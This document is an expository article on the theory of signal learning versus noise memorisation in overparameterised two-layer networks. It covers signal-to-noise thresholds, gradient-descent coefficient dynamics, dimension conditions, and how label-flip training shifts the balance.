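# Signal learning and noise memorisation in overparameterised neural networks: the Allen-Zhu and Li account and its evidence

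## Two ways a network can fit its training data

A neural network that learns to recognise cars from labelled photographs can classify a training photograph correctly in two ways. It can respond to the wheels, which most other photographs of cars also contain, or to a pattern of speckle, for instance from the camera's sensor, that occurs only in that photograph. Either way, the training error on the photograph is zero, but only responding to the wheels helps with new photographs, because they won't contain the same speckle.

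A signal is a feature that many examples of a class share and that predicts the label on new data, such as the wheels in photographs of cars. Input noise is content of a single input that has nothing to do with its label and does not recur, such as the speckle in one photograph. In signal learning, a network's weights grow along a shared feature. In noise memorisation, they grow along the input noise of particular training examples, so the network fits those examples one by one. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses the car as its standard illustration. Headlights, wheels or windows each suffice to identify a car, but a car that faces the camera may show no wheels. The paper proves that, on data with this structure, a single network learns some of the shared features and then memorises the examples that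 lack them.

### The network in the proofs

The theorems concern a much smaller model than a working image classifier. Each input is a list of patches, and each patch is a vector of numbers. For example, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels gives 256 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, with 48 numbers in each. A few patches carry a signal and the rest carry noise. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simplifies this to two patches per input. One is $y\mu$, a fixed signal vector $\mu$ multiplied by the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The other is a random Gaussian vector $\xi$, drawn anew for each example.

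The network is a two-layer convolutional network. Its first layer is a set of filters, which are weight vectors of the same length as a patch. Each filter takes its inner product with every patch and passes the result through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The second layer adds up the results for each class. (Both papers alter the ReLU so that small positive values shrink further. Allen-Zhu and Li round off the corner at zero, and Cao and colleagues raise the output to a power greater than two.)

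Gradient descent then changes the filters in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the cross-entropy loss. With two classes and network output $f$, the loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = y f$ is the margin by which the network classifies the example correctly. The weight of that example in the next step is $1/(1+e^{z})$. This is one half at a margin of zero and under one per cent at a margin of five, so an example that the network already classifies by a wide margin has little effect on further training. According to Microsoft Research's plain-language account of the ensemble paper, a network misses some features because too few examples still need them, not because it lacks capacity.

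Each step adds to a filter some multiple of the patches in the training set and nothing else. After $t$ steps, a filter that counts towards class $j$ (again $+1$ or $-1$) therefore has the form

$$w^{(t)} = w^{(0)} + j\,\gamma^{(t)} \frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^{(t)} \frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ measures signal learning, and each $\rho_i$ measures how far the filter has memorised the noise of training example $i$. The two processes can be measured separately in this model because the data are built from a known signal $\mu$ and known noise $\xi_i$, which are not known for photographs.

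A network can fit its training data perfectly using only noise because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose there are 100 training examples with noise vectors of 10,000 dimensions, and each noise vector is multiplied by its label, divided by its squared length, and added to the others. The inner product of this sum with any training example's noise is that example's label, give or take about 0.1. With a new example's noise, the inner product is only about 0.1 in size, and its sign is unrelated to the label. Cao and colleagues note more generally that once the dimension exceeds the number of examples, a classifier that uses only the noise can fit the whole training set but does no better than chance on new data.

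Feature learning also differs from the kernel regime, in which the weights of a very wide network with a suitable random start hardly move from their initial values, and the network behaves like its own linear approximation. Its output on an input $x$ is then roughly what it was before training plus a correction $\sum_k \Delta_k\, g_k(x)$, where $\Delta_k$ is the change in weight number $k$ and $g_k(x)$ is the sensitivity of the untrained network's output to that weight. The $g_k$ act as features fixed by the random start. Training only chooses how to weight them, so no filter learns to detect wheels. *Demystifying Optimization and Generalization of Deep Learning via Feature Learning Theory*, a set of slides by Han and Huang (2025), compares how far the weights move in total. In the kernel regime this distance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the network's width, whereas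 under feature learning it stays above a constant. The claim that a network learns some features and memorises the remainder is about feature learning, because it depends on what the network picks up first. A kernel model with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, which training reaches regardless of what it picks up first.

### The random-label experiment

The best-known demonstration that real networks can memorise is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The researchers gave every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a random label and trained standard networks without changing any other setting. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters for 50,000 training images, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels but 9.78% on test images,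 no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with a thousand categories, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

The networks also fitted images of random pixels, and began to converge sooner on those than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because random images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object. This explanation agrees with the geometry above.

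A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit its whole training set, even with random labels. Ordinary image classifiers can do this. Because random labels contain no signal, a network can fit them only by memorising. This shows that the network has the capacity to memorise, but not that it memorises anything when the labels are correct. Experiments with partly random labels address that question more directly. The networks still fitted all the training data, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to chance. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that a network can capture the remaining signal and fit the rest by brute force.

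### Three meanings of "noise"

The word "noise" has at least three meanings in this literature. Input noise is the speckle in an input. Label noise is a wrong label, such as "cat" on a photograph of a car. Allen-Zhu and Li also include feature noise, meaning faint traces of features, mostly those of other classes, scattered over the patches of an input.

In the ensemble paper, feature noise serves to make the data hard for a linear classifier. With $k$ classes, an input has $k^2$ patches, and the trace of any one feature in a patch is at most $k^{-1.5}$. For 100 classes, that means 10,000 patches and traces of up to 0.001. A linear classifier adds up all the patches, so the traces of a feature that is not really present could total 10, against roughly 1 from a feature that is. The rounded ReLU avoids this problem by shrinking each trace before the sum. Because the same traces appear in many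 examples, they are of little use for memorising, which requires telling one training photograph from all the others.

It is important to distinguish input noise from wrong labels. Allen-Zhu and Li assume that every label is correct, and Cao and colleagues mention flipped labels only as an optional extra. Many of the experiments, however, corrupt labels on purpose. A network that reproduces a random wrong label must have memorised it, so how often it reproduces these labels is a direct measure of memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this measure on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels wrong. A penalty on memorisation lowered training accuracy on the wrong labels and left accuracy on the intact ones high. This result does not show how many of the correctly labelled examples the network had fitted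 through noise specific to each image.

Some measures of memorisation cannot detect when a network has memorised correctly labelled photographs. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) divides the information in a network's predictions into several terms. Its memorisation term is the dependence between the prediction and the observed label once the true class is known. If all the labels are correct, the observed label is the true class, so the term is zero however many photographs the network has memorised.

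Fitting a mislabelled example also differs from fitting a correctly labelled one that lacks the usual feature. A car labelled "cat" still has its wheels, and a network that has learned wheels will classify it as a car until something specific to that photograph outweighs them. A correctly labelled car seen from the front shows no wheels, so the speckle can determine the classification without having to outweigh them. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts input noise and wrong labels into one model, so that the two can vary separately. With a constant share of labels flipped, the network first learns the signal and assigns all the examples, including the mislabelled ones, to their true classes. Later, the noise coefficients overtake the signal coefficients for some of the mislabelled examples, and the predictions for those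 examples switch to the wrong labels. Without flipped labels, the same network fits all the training data and generalises well. In this theorem, the flipped labels harm test accuracy because the test inputs contain noise vectors from the training set, which the paper includes to imitate misleading features that recur in real data. Speckle that never recurred would be a milder test.

Experiments also find a difference between how networks retain mislabelled examples and rare ones. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, trained networks on one half of a dataset until they fitted it perfectly, then continued training them on the other half and recorded when they permanently forgot each example from the first. The networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly, but were slow to forget correctly labelled examples from small subgroups of a class.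 How quickly the networks had learned the examples separated the two groups poorly. A likely explanation is that the second half contains many ordinary, correctly labelled images that conflict with a mislabelled example, but very few that conflict with a rare one. An image that shows only one feature of its class is closer to the rare case, so a finding about how networks store wrong labels may well not apply to it.

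Networks do not always fit wrong labels at the same stage of training. *NoiseBench* (2024) compared real and simulated labelling errors in named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people and places in text. Networks fitted the simulated errors late in training, after a phase of useful learning, but began fitting the real errors at once, presumably because real mistakes follow patterns. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), a study of modular arithmetic, networks fitted the wrong labels before the right ones.

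### Where the idea came from

Before the ensemble paper, Yuanzhi Li, Wei and Ma asked in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (2019) why networks generalise better when training starts with large steps. Their data contain two sorts of pattern. One is simple in form but needs many examples to learn well. The other consists of a few fixed shapes that a simple classifier cannot separate but a neural network can easily store. In the informal version of the theorem, 60% of the examples contain both patterns, 20% contain only the simple pattern, and 20% contain only the shapes. A network that takes small steps stores the shapes first. It then already classifies the 60% correctly, so it has to learn the simple pattern from the 20% of examples that contain it alone. Large steps are too noisy for storing shapes, so a network that begins with them learns the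 simple pattern from all the examples that contain it, 80% of the data, and learns the shapes once the steps shrink.

They imitated this on CIFAR-10 by adding a 7-by-7-pixel patch to most of the images. A network trained with a small learning rate from the start reached 70% accuracy on unpatched images, compared with about 83% when trained on the ordinary dataset.

The shapes recur in thousands of examples and predict the label on new ones, so they are a signal in the sense used here, even though Li and colleagues call them memorisable. The later work keeps the idea of crowding out, in which an example that one pattern already fits contributes little to learning another.

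Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification* (2020) is about adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail. It models inputs as sparse combinations of features plus noise, and proves that ordinary training finds features that generalise but also leaves in each neuron a small "dense mixture", a component that correlates with the average of the training data. The mixture does almost no harm on normal inputs but makes the network easy to attack. It appears even with unlimited training data, so it is not memorisation of individual examples. Trained weights can therefore contain something that is neither a clean feature nor the stored noise of an example, which makes it hard to divide them into those two categories.

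The ensemble paper came at the end of that year. In the 2019 work by Li, Wei and Ma, the two patterns are dissimilar, and the step size determines which one a network learns. The ensemble paper treats the features of a class as equivalent, so the random initialisation determines which one is learned. Allen-Zhu and Li also describe the earlier proof as confined to the kernel regime, which is only partly fair because the kernel in that proof changes during training.

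From 2022 the signal-noise literature became the main line of work, and it usually starts from Cao and colleagues' two-patch model. Their main result is that the signal-to-noise ratio and the number of training examples together determine whether a network that fits its training set perfectly also does well on new data. Han and Huang's slides cover extensions to transformers, diffusion models and other training algorithms. More recently, *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) applies the model to making a network forget chosen examples, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracks signal weights and noise coefficients through adversarial training.

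All of these proofs use data whose signal and noise the authors defined themselves. Whether both processes occur in networks trained on correctly labelled photographs or text is an empirical question. If they do, the next question is whether the data, the training method or the random initialisation pushes a network towards one or the other. The hardest question is whether the two can be separated after training, so that what a network has memorised can be removed without losing what it has learned.

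## The signal-to-noise threshold between learning and memorising

For their two-patch data, Cao and colleagues proved how strong the signal must be, given the number of training examples, for a network to learn it instead of memorising the noise. The noise vector $\xi$ is at right angles to the signal $\mu$, and each of its coordinates has a standard deviation of about $\sigma_p$. In $d$ dimensions its length is therefore close to $\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

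$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}}.$$

At an SNR of 0.1, the noise vectors are ten times as long as the signal $\mu$. Every label is correct and every input contains $\mu$ at full strength, so a network that responds only to $\mu$ classifies every input correctly, however long the noise vectors are.

The network has $m$ filters for each class and raises each positive response to a power $q$ greater than two. With $q = 3$, a response of 0.1 becomes 0.001 and a response of 2 becomes 8. The proof depends on this power turning small differences between responses into large ones.

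### How the coefficients grow

In the decomposition of a filter for class $j$ into its initial value, the signal and the training noise, the signal coefficient $\gamma$ and the noise coefficients $\rho_i$ all start at zero. Each gradient-descent step then changes them as follows:

$$\gamma^{(t+1)} = \gamma^{(t)} + \frac{\eta\,\|\mu\|^2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i^{(t)}\,\sigma'\big(\langle w^{(t)}, y_i\mu\rangle\big),$$

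$$\rho_i^{(t+1)} = \rho_i^{(t)} + j y_i\,\frac{\eta\,\|\xi_i\|^2}{nm}\; g_i^{(t)}\,\sigma'\big(\langle w^{(t)}, \xi_i\rangle\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $g_i = 1/(1+e^{z_i})$ is the weight of example $i$ at margin $z_i$. The last factor, $\sigma'$, is the slope of the activation function. It equals $q$ times the response raised to the power $q-1$ when the response is positive, and zero otherwise, so a filter changes fastest in the directions it already responds to.

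The rule for $\gamma$ sums over all the examples, because they all contain the same $\mu$, while only example $i$ contributes to $\rho_i$. Each rule also contains the squared length of its own vector, which favours the noise whenever the noise vectors are longer than the signal vector.

The signal coefficient never falls. A noise coefficient rises if the example belongs to the filter's own class. Otherwise it falls until the filter no longer responds to that example's noise, where the slope is zero and the coefficient stops changing. Earlier proofs, including Allen-Zhu and Li's, tracked the inner products of the filters with the signal and the noise. These can rise and fall because the noise vectors overlap slightly, so a change along one also changes the response to the others. Coefficients that move in only one direction are easier to bound, and the decomposition remains a standard tool.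 *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025), for example, uses it to study training that adds random noise to protect the privacy of individual records.

### A race between signal and noise

The network starts with very small weights, so its outputs are near zero and every example has a weight $g_i$ of about one half. While this lasts, the filters hardly affect one another. Let $a$ be the response to the signal of the filter that happens to respond to it most strongly, and $b$ the strongest response to the noise of one particular example. Without the constants that both rules share, the changes per step are

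$$\Delta a \approx \|\mu\|^2 a^{q-1}, \qquad \Delta b \approx \frac{\|\xi\|^2}{n}\, b^{q-1}.$$

With random initial weights of size $\sigma_0$, the starting values are about $\sigma_0\|\mu\|$ and $\sigma_0\|\xi\|$, so the longer vector also gets a head start.

A quantity that grows in proportion to a power of itself above one stays small for a long time and then shoots up. For a growth rate $k a^{q-1}$, the time until this happens is $1/\big((q-2)\,k\,a_0^{q-2}\big)$, where $a_0$ is the starting value. Inserting the two rates and the two starting values gives

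$$T_{\text{signal}} \propto \frac{1}{\sigma_0^{q-2}\,\|\mu\|^{q}}, \qquad T_{\text{noise}} \propto \frac{n}{\sigma_0^{q-2}\,\|\xi\|^{q}}, \qquad \frac{T_{\text{noise}}}{T_{\text{signal}}} \approx n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^{q}.$$

The step size, the number of filters and the size of the initial weights all cancel out. The signal response starts growing rapidly before the noise responses if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is well above one, and after them if it is well below one.

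With $q = 3$ and 1,000 training examples, the threshold is an SNR of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. At that SNR, the noise vectors are ten times as long as the signal, which makes their growth rate 100 times as large and their starting value ten times as large. The signal exactly offsets this thousandfold advantage because all 1,000 examples share it. The network learns the signal at an SNR of 0.2, where $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3$ is 8, and memorises the noise at 0.05, where it is 0.125.

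When either the signal or the noise responses take off first, the other has grown very little by then. With $q = 3$, a response that would take off at time $T$ has the value $b_0/(1-t/T)$ at time $t$. At an SNR of 0.2, the signal takes off when the noise responses are an eighth of the way to their own take-off time and have grown by only about 14%. Once the network has learned the signal, every example has a wide margin and a weight near zero, so the noise coefficients almost stop growing. At an SNR of 0.05, the network fits each example through that example's noise before the signal response has grown by more than 14%, and the signal response remains smaller than the noise responses from then on.

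The exponent depends on the activation function. When the network squares its positive responses, growth is exponential and the head start has only a logarithmic effect, so the same argument gives a threshold of $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 \approx 1$. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) reaches this result for ordinary gradient descent, with noise memorisation dominating throughout training when the SNR is below about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.03 for 1,000 examples. According to Han and Huang, a 2024 theorem by Jiang and colleagues gives the same condition for a small transformer with a single attention head and an input of one signal token among many noise tokens. The attention settles on the signal token above the threshold and on the noise below it.

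### The two theorems and their proof

Cao and colleagues turn the race into a pair of theorems. The first, their Theorem 4.3, applies when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ exceeds a constant times some logarithms. With probability at least $1-1/d$, training then reaches a step at which:

- for each class, at least one filter has a signal coefficient of constant size;
- all noise coefficients are at most about $\sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$, the size of the filters' initial responses to noise;
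- the training loss is below any chosen target $\varepsilon$;
- the test loss is at most $6\varepsilon + e^{-n^2}$.

Theorem 4.4 covers the opposite case, in which $1/(n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q)$ exceeds such a quantity. For every training example, some filter then has a noise coefficient of constant size, while the signal coefficients stay near the size of the initial responses to the signal. The training loss again falls below $\varepsilon$, so it does not distinguish the two cases, but the test loss stays above a constant however small $\varepsilon$ is.

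The proof has two stages. The first stage, the race itself, ends when the leading coefficient reaches 2. Until then the example weights stay between fixed bounds, so the update rules can be analysed one at a time. In the second stage the example weights shrink at different speeds, and all the coefficients affect one another. The proof then compares the network with a reference network, which consists of the initial filters plus a large multiple of $\mu$. Each step brings the network's filters closer to this reference as long as the training loss is above $\varepsilon$. The distance at the start of the stage is finite, so the sum of the losses over all steps is finite too, and the loss must be below $\varepsilon$ at some step.

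The bound on the summed losses also limits how much further the noise coefficients can grow, because each increase in a coefficient is proportional to an example's weight, which is never larger than that example's loss. The upper bound on the noise coefficients at most doubles during the second stage. In the memorising case, the reference network contains the noise vectors instead of $\mu$.

The bound on the test loss follows from the small noise coefficients. With very high probability, every filter's response to the noise in a new input is below one half, as are the responses to the noise in the training inputs. The margin on a new input therefore differs by at most 1 from the margin on a well-fitted training example, so its loss is at most six times as large. The term $e^{-n^2}$ accounts for the rare inputs with an unusually large noise response.

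Cao and colleagues call the first case benign overfitting, but the network in it has not memorised anything. It classifies both training and new examples correctly because it has learned the signal. The theorem shows that a network may not memorise even when it has ample capacity to do so, which is different from showing that memorising can be harmless.

The theorems are also less sharp for a dataset of fixed size than the phrase "phase transition" suggests. For $q = 3$, the exact condition for signal learning in the appendix contains a factor of 4,096, besides logarithms and an unspecified constant. With 1,000 examples, this factor alone raises the SNR at which the theorem guarantees learning from 0.1 to 1.6. A factor of about 213 in the condition for noise memorisation lowers the SNR at which memorisation is guaranteed to about 0.017. Between these two values, neither theorem applies, although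 comparing how fast the network learns signal and noise still suggests which will win.

### Flipped labels and the ordinary ReLU

A network can fit a flipped label only by memorising, since the signal in that example points to the other class. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, flip each label with a small probability $p$. They also replace the powered activation with the ordinary ReLU, which practical networks use far more often. Since the test labels contain flips as well, no classifier can have an error below $p$. Training drives the loss towards zero, and the test error then depends on a new condition:

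- if $n\|\mu\|^4 \ge C_1\sigma_p^4 d$, the test error is at most $p + \exp\!\big(-n\|\mu\|^4/(C_2\sigma_p^4 d)\big)$;
- if $n\|\mu\|^4 \le C_3\sigma_p^4 d$, the test error is at least $p + 0.1$.

$C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are fixed constants. In terms of the SNR, the threshold is $n\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4 \approx 1$.

The ordinary ReLU has slope 1 for every positive response, so neither the signal coefficient $\gamma$ nor the noise coefficients grow faster as they get larger. In each step, $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $\|\mu\|^2$, and the sum of the noise coefficients grows in proportion to $\|\xi\|^2$. The ratio of $\gamma$ to that sum is therefore about $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ throughout training.

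Early in training, every example, correctly labelled or not, acquires noise coefficients of at least 2 in all the filters of its labelled class that responded to its noise at the start. This holds even when no labels are flipped, since the theorem allows $p$ to be zero. The network thus memorises its whole training set, but above the threshold it still predicts new examples almost as well as any classifier could.

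As a rough calculation, suppose there are 1,000 examples in a million dimensions, with an SNR of 0.01 and each noise coefficient about 1. The noise coefficients add up to 1,000, and the signal coefficient is 1,000 times $0.01^2$, or 0.1. On a training example, the response to its own noise is ten times the response to the signal, which is how the network fits the flipped labels. On a new example, the memorised noise vectors overlap with the new noise only by chance. These overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a response of about $\sqrt{n/d}$, or 0.03. The signal response of 0.1 is three times that, so the signal determines the prediction. At an SNR of 0.003, the signal response would be only 0.009, and chance overlaps would determine the prediction. The two responses are equal when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \sqrt{n/d}$, which is the threshold above.

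In the car example, this network would recognise each training photograph mainly by its speckle and each new photograph by its wheels. This is benign overfitting in the full sense, which the powered activation does not produce. So a test of how a network classifies its training images may be a poor guide to how it classifies new ones.

Flipped labels don't prevent signal learning as long as they are rare. A mislabelled example subtracts from the update for the signal coefficient $\gamma$, where a correctly labelled one adds to it. If the network fitted the correctly labelled examples first, their weights in the update would shrink, and the mislabelled minority could then push $\gamma$ down. Kou and colleagues rule this out by showing that the margins of any two training examples never differ by more than a constant. This bounds the ratio of their weights, so the correctly labelled majority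 always outweighs a small enough mislabelled minority. The margins stay close because an example with a smaller margin has a larger weight, which makes its noise coefficients grow faster until its margin catches up.

This balance depends on the network fitting the training data mostly through the noise. The theorem requires $d$ to be much larger than $n\|\mu\|^2/\sigma_p^2$, or equivalently $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be small, so Han and Huang describe it as a result for the low-SNR regime. Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues proved that when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is of constant size, the network instead learns the signal first and fits the flipped labels later.

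Kou and colleagues simulated the model with 20 training examples, 10% flipped labels and between 100 and 1,100 dimensions. With 100 dimensions and a signal of length 5, the training loss converged to zero and the test error reached the minimum of 0.1. The largest and smallest margins stayed within 6 of each other. This run does not meet the theorem's conditions, since $n^2 = 400$ exceeds the dimension and $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 5. Its success suggests that those conditions are stricter than necessary.

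### Data that no linear classifier can separate

In both models so far, a single direction separates the classes, so a linear classifier could do as well as the network. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) studies data on which linear classifiers fail. For two orthogonal vectors $a$ and $b$, the signal patch is $\pm(a+b)$ in the first class and $\pm(a-b)$ in the second. Reversing the sign of an input does not change its class, so every linear classifier is right exactly half the time. The network has to learn both directions for each class, and it divides them among its filters. A filter of the first class grows towards $a+b$ if its random initial value points more towards $a+b$ than $-(a+b)$, and towards $-(a+b)$ otherwise.

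If the angle between $a+b$ and $a-b$ is more than 60 degrees, the conditions for benign and harmful overfitting are the same as those of Kou and colleagues, apart from the constants. The harder task therefore needs at most a constant factor more data.

The 60-degree limit comes from the proof. When the two signals are not at right angles, examples of one class also push the other class's filters, by an amount proportional to the cosine of the angle between the signals. The proof bounds the ratio between the weights of any two examples by about 2, so it can guarantee that a filter's own class has the larger effect only if the cosine is below one half, which means an angle above 60 degrees.

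For signals closer together than that, Meng and colleagues use a different argument, which leaves their conditions for benign and harmful overfitting a factor of about $m/(1-\cos\theta)^2$ apart in $\|\mu\|^4$, where $\theta$ is the angle. With 40 filters per class and a cosine of 0.8, the factor is 1,000. The conditions also no longer depend on the number of examples, because this theorem assumes larger initial weights than the first theorem permits.

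Their simulations used those values, a cosine of 0.8 and 40 filters, and varied the number of examples, the dimension and the signal length. The boundaries between high and low test accuracy were straight lines when plotted against $\sigma_p^4 d/\|\mu\|^4$ and $n$, as the first theorem would predict if it held at this angle. So the gap probably comes from a weakness in the second argument, not from the network itself.

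### The dimension condition

All these proofs need far more dimensions than real datasets have. They assume that the noise vectors are nearly at right angles, so that memorising one example hardly affects the others. Two random vectors in $d$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of their length. In the worst case, one vector's overlaps with $n$ others add up to $n/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ must be larger than about $n^2$ to keep the total small.

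The requirement is much stricter for the powered activation, because the overlaps must not disturb the competition between signal learning and noise memorisation, which starts from tiny values. With $q = 3$, the proof of Cao and colleagues requires initial responses no larger than about $1/(m^2 n)$. The summed overlaps $n/\sqrt{d}$ must be smaller still, which gives $d > m^4n^4$, up to logarithms. The worked example with 1,000 training examples would need at least $10^{12}$ dimensions, or $10^{16}$ with ten filters per class.

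Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, consider the assumption of near-orthogonal data a key limitation of earlier work, including that of Cao and Kou and their colleagues. The paper's proof requires only that $d$ exceed a constant multiple of $n$. Karhadkar and colleagues show that a network trained with the hinge loss, which ignores examples once their margin reaches 1, ends up with weights almost as small as fitting the data allows. They derive the test error from that, without tracking individual coefficients.

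In their model, each input is a single vector, the sum of signal and noise, and $k$ of the $n$ labels are wrong. Overfitting is benign if the signal makes up at least about $1/k$ of the vector's squared length. It is harmful, with a test error of at least one eighth, if the signal makes up less than about $1/d$. When $k$ and $d$ are both proportional to $n$, both bounds correspond to an SNR of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The formula of Kou and colleagues gives the same value for $d = n$, although their proof does not cover this case.

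| Theorem | Dimension must exceed about | With 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, $q = 3$ | $m^4n^4$ | $6\times10^{18}$ times $m^4$ |
| Kou and colleagues | $n^2$ | $2.5\times10^{9}$ |
| Meng and colleagues, angle above 60° | $n^2$ | $2.5\times10^{9}$ |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | $n$ | 50,000 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so it fails even the mildest of these conditions. Yet networks can memorise random labels on CIFAR-10, so memorising does not require noise vectors at right angles to one another. The proofs require this because overlaps between noise vectors are hard to control.

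It is less certain whether the thresholds themselves hold in lower dimensions. The simulations by Meng and colleagues are encouraging. The boundary followed the predicted line even in those with 200 dimensions and up to 598 examples, where the noise vectors cannot all be nearly orthogonal. However, the plots show only test accuracy, so it is unclear whether the networks had fitted all their training data at those settings.

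Meng and colleagues also go beyond their theorem when they compare their network with kernel methods. They conclude that, for a signal about as long as a single coordinate of the noise, the network needs somewhat more than $d$ examples, whereas kernel methods need more than $d^2$ on a related problem. They present this comparison as informal because the data models differ. A more serious problem is that their theorem assumes that $d$ is larger than $n^2$, so it does not cover cases with more examples than dimensions.

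### Noise that differs between classes

The theorems predict that a network trained on data with a weak signal will fit that data but fail on new data. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, object that this rarely happens to real overparameterised networks. They attribute the mismatch to the assumption that noise has the same distribution in every class. In their model, noise varies more along some directions than others, and those directions depend on the class. A memorised noise vector then overlaps more with new noise from its own class than with noise from other classes, so memorising it can help the network classify new data.

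Their theorem replaces the single threshold with two. The first compares the signal with the noise and reduces to the condition of Kou and colleagues when all classes have the same noise. The second compares how strongly a class's noise overlaps with itself and with the noise of other classes. Overfitting is certain to be harmful only if both ratios are small. If only the second is large, the theorem guarantees good predictions for atypical ("long-tailed") examples, but not for all examples. It also suggests that adding data from other classes can hurt a class's atypical examples, because the memorised noise of the larger classes then dominates.

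This result supports only limited conclusions about memorisation, for two reasons. First, the noise directions depend on the class, so the noise carries information about the label that recurs across examples. This makes it partly a spread-out signal rather than pure input noise. Second, Xu and Chen define long-tailed examples by how strongly the trained network responds to their noise. The guarantee therefore covers examples whose noise already resembles what the network has stored for their class, which makes the good predictions less surprising.

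Their argument identifies a weakness in the simpler model. If real images contain many faint regularities of this kind, much of what the model treats as noise would help on new data, and the SNR would overstate how prone real networks are to harmful overfitting. However, their proof has the same dimension problem, since it also requires $d$ to exceed about $n^2$ if all classes have the same noise.

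### All or nothing

In the two-patch model with the powered activation, the network either learns the signal and memorises nothing, or memorises every example and learns almost no signal, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's network does some of both. Both proofs rely on an activation that shrinks small responses, so the difference must lie mainly in the data. Every example in the two-patch model contains the same signal at the same strength, so once the network has learned it, no example is left to memorise. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, some examples strongly show only one of their class's features. A network that has learned a different feature still gets these examples wrong, so it memorises them.

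The race gives a rough estimate of whether the network learns a second feature after fitting most examples through a first. At an SNR of 0.2 and with $q = 3$, the second feature scores 8 if 1,000 examples are still unfitted, so the network learns it before memorising the noise. If the network has already fitted 950 of them through the first feature, their weights in the gradient are close to zero, and only 50 examples still drive the learning of the second. The score then falls to 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the network memorises these 50 even though the feature is as strong as before. On this reading, $n$ should count the examples that the network has not yet fitted by other means, and that number changes during training.

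The training objective can also lead a network to learn both signal and noise. Han and Huang compare classifiers with diffusion models, which learn to remove added noise from their inputs. On the same two-patch data, a diffusion model can settle at a point where its filters respond to signal and noise in a ratio of about $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. This quantity acts as a threshold for a classifier, but for a diffusion model it sets only the proportions. A diffusion model has to reproduce the whole input, including the noise patch, while a classifier can stop learning once either patch gives the right label.

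## How changes to training shift the balance: proofs and planted-data tests

The threshold between learning and memorising in the two-patch model applies to plain gradient descent. Other training methods can move the threshold without changing the data, because they change how fast the signal and noise coefficients grow or how long the examples keep changing them. Several groups have proved that such a method makes a network learn a signal it would otherwise miss. They tested most of these results on data in which they had planted the signal or the noise themselves.

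### Random label flips

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, analyse a method that flips each training label with a small probability $p$ at every step. Each flip lasts one step, so every example has its correct label most of the time. In experiments with fixed wrong labels, by contrast, the same examples stay mislabelled throughout training.

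The theorems cover the two-patch model with a squared activation, at SNRs below its threshold of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. In this range, plain gradient descent has a test error of at least 24%. With random flips, the training loss never gets close to zero, but the network reaches a test error of at most $2e^{-Cd/n^2}$ for some constant $C$, which is tiny when the dimension $d$ is much larger than $n^2$.

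The flips limit how far the network can memorise an example. Suppose the network classifies an example by a margin $z$. On a step with the correct label, the example pushes its noise coefficient up with weight $1/(1+e^{z})$. On a step with the flipped label, it pushes the coefficient down with weight $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to one if the margin is wide. The average push is

$$\frac{1-p}{1+e^{z}} - \frac{p}{1+e^{-z}},$$

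which is zero at $z = \log\frac{1-p}{p}$. With 10% flips, this margin is about 2.2. Nine upward pushes of 0.1 then cancel one downward push of 0.9, and the noise coefficient stops growing.

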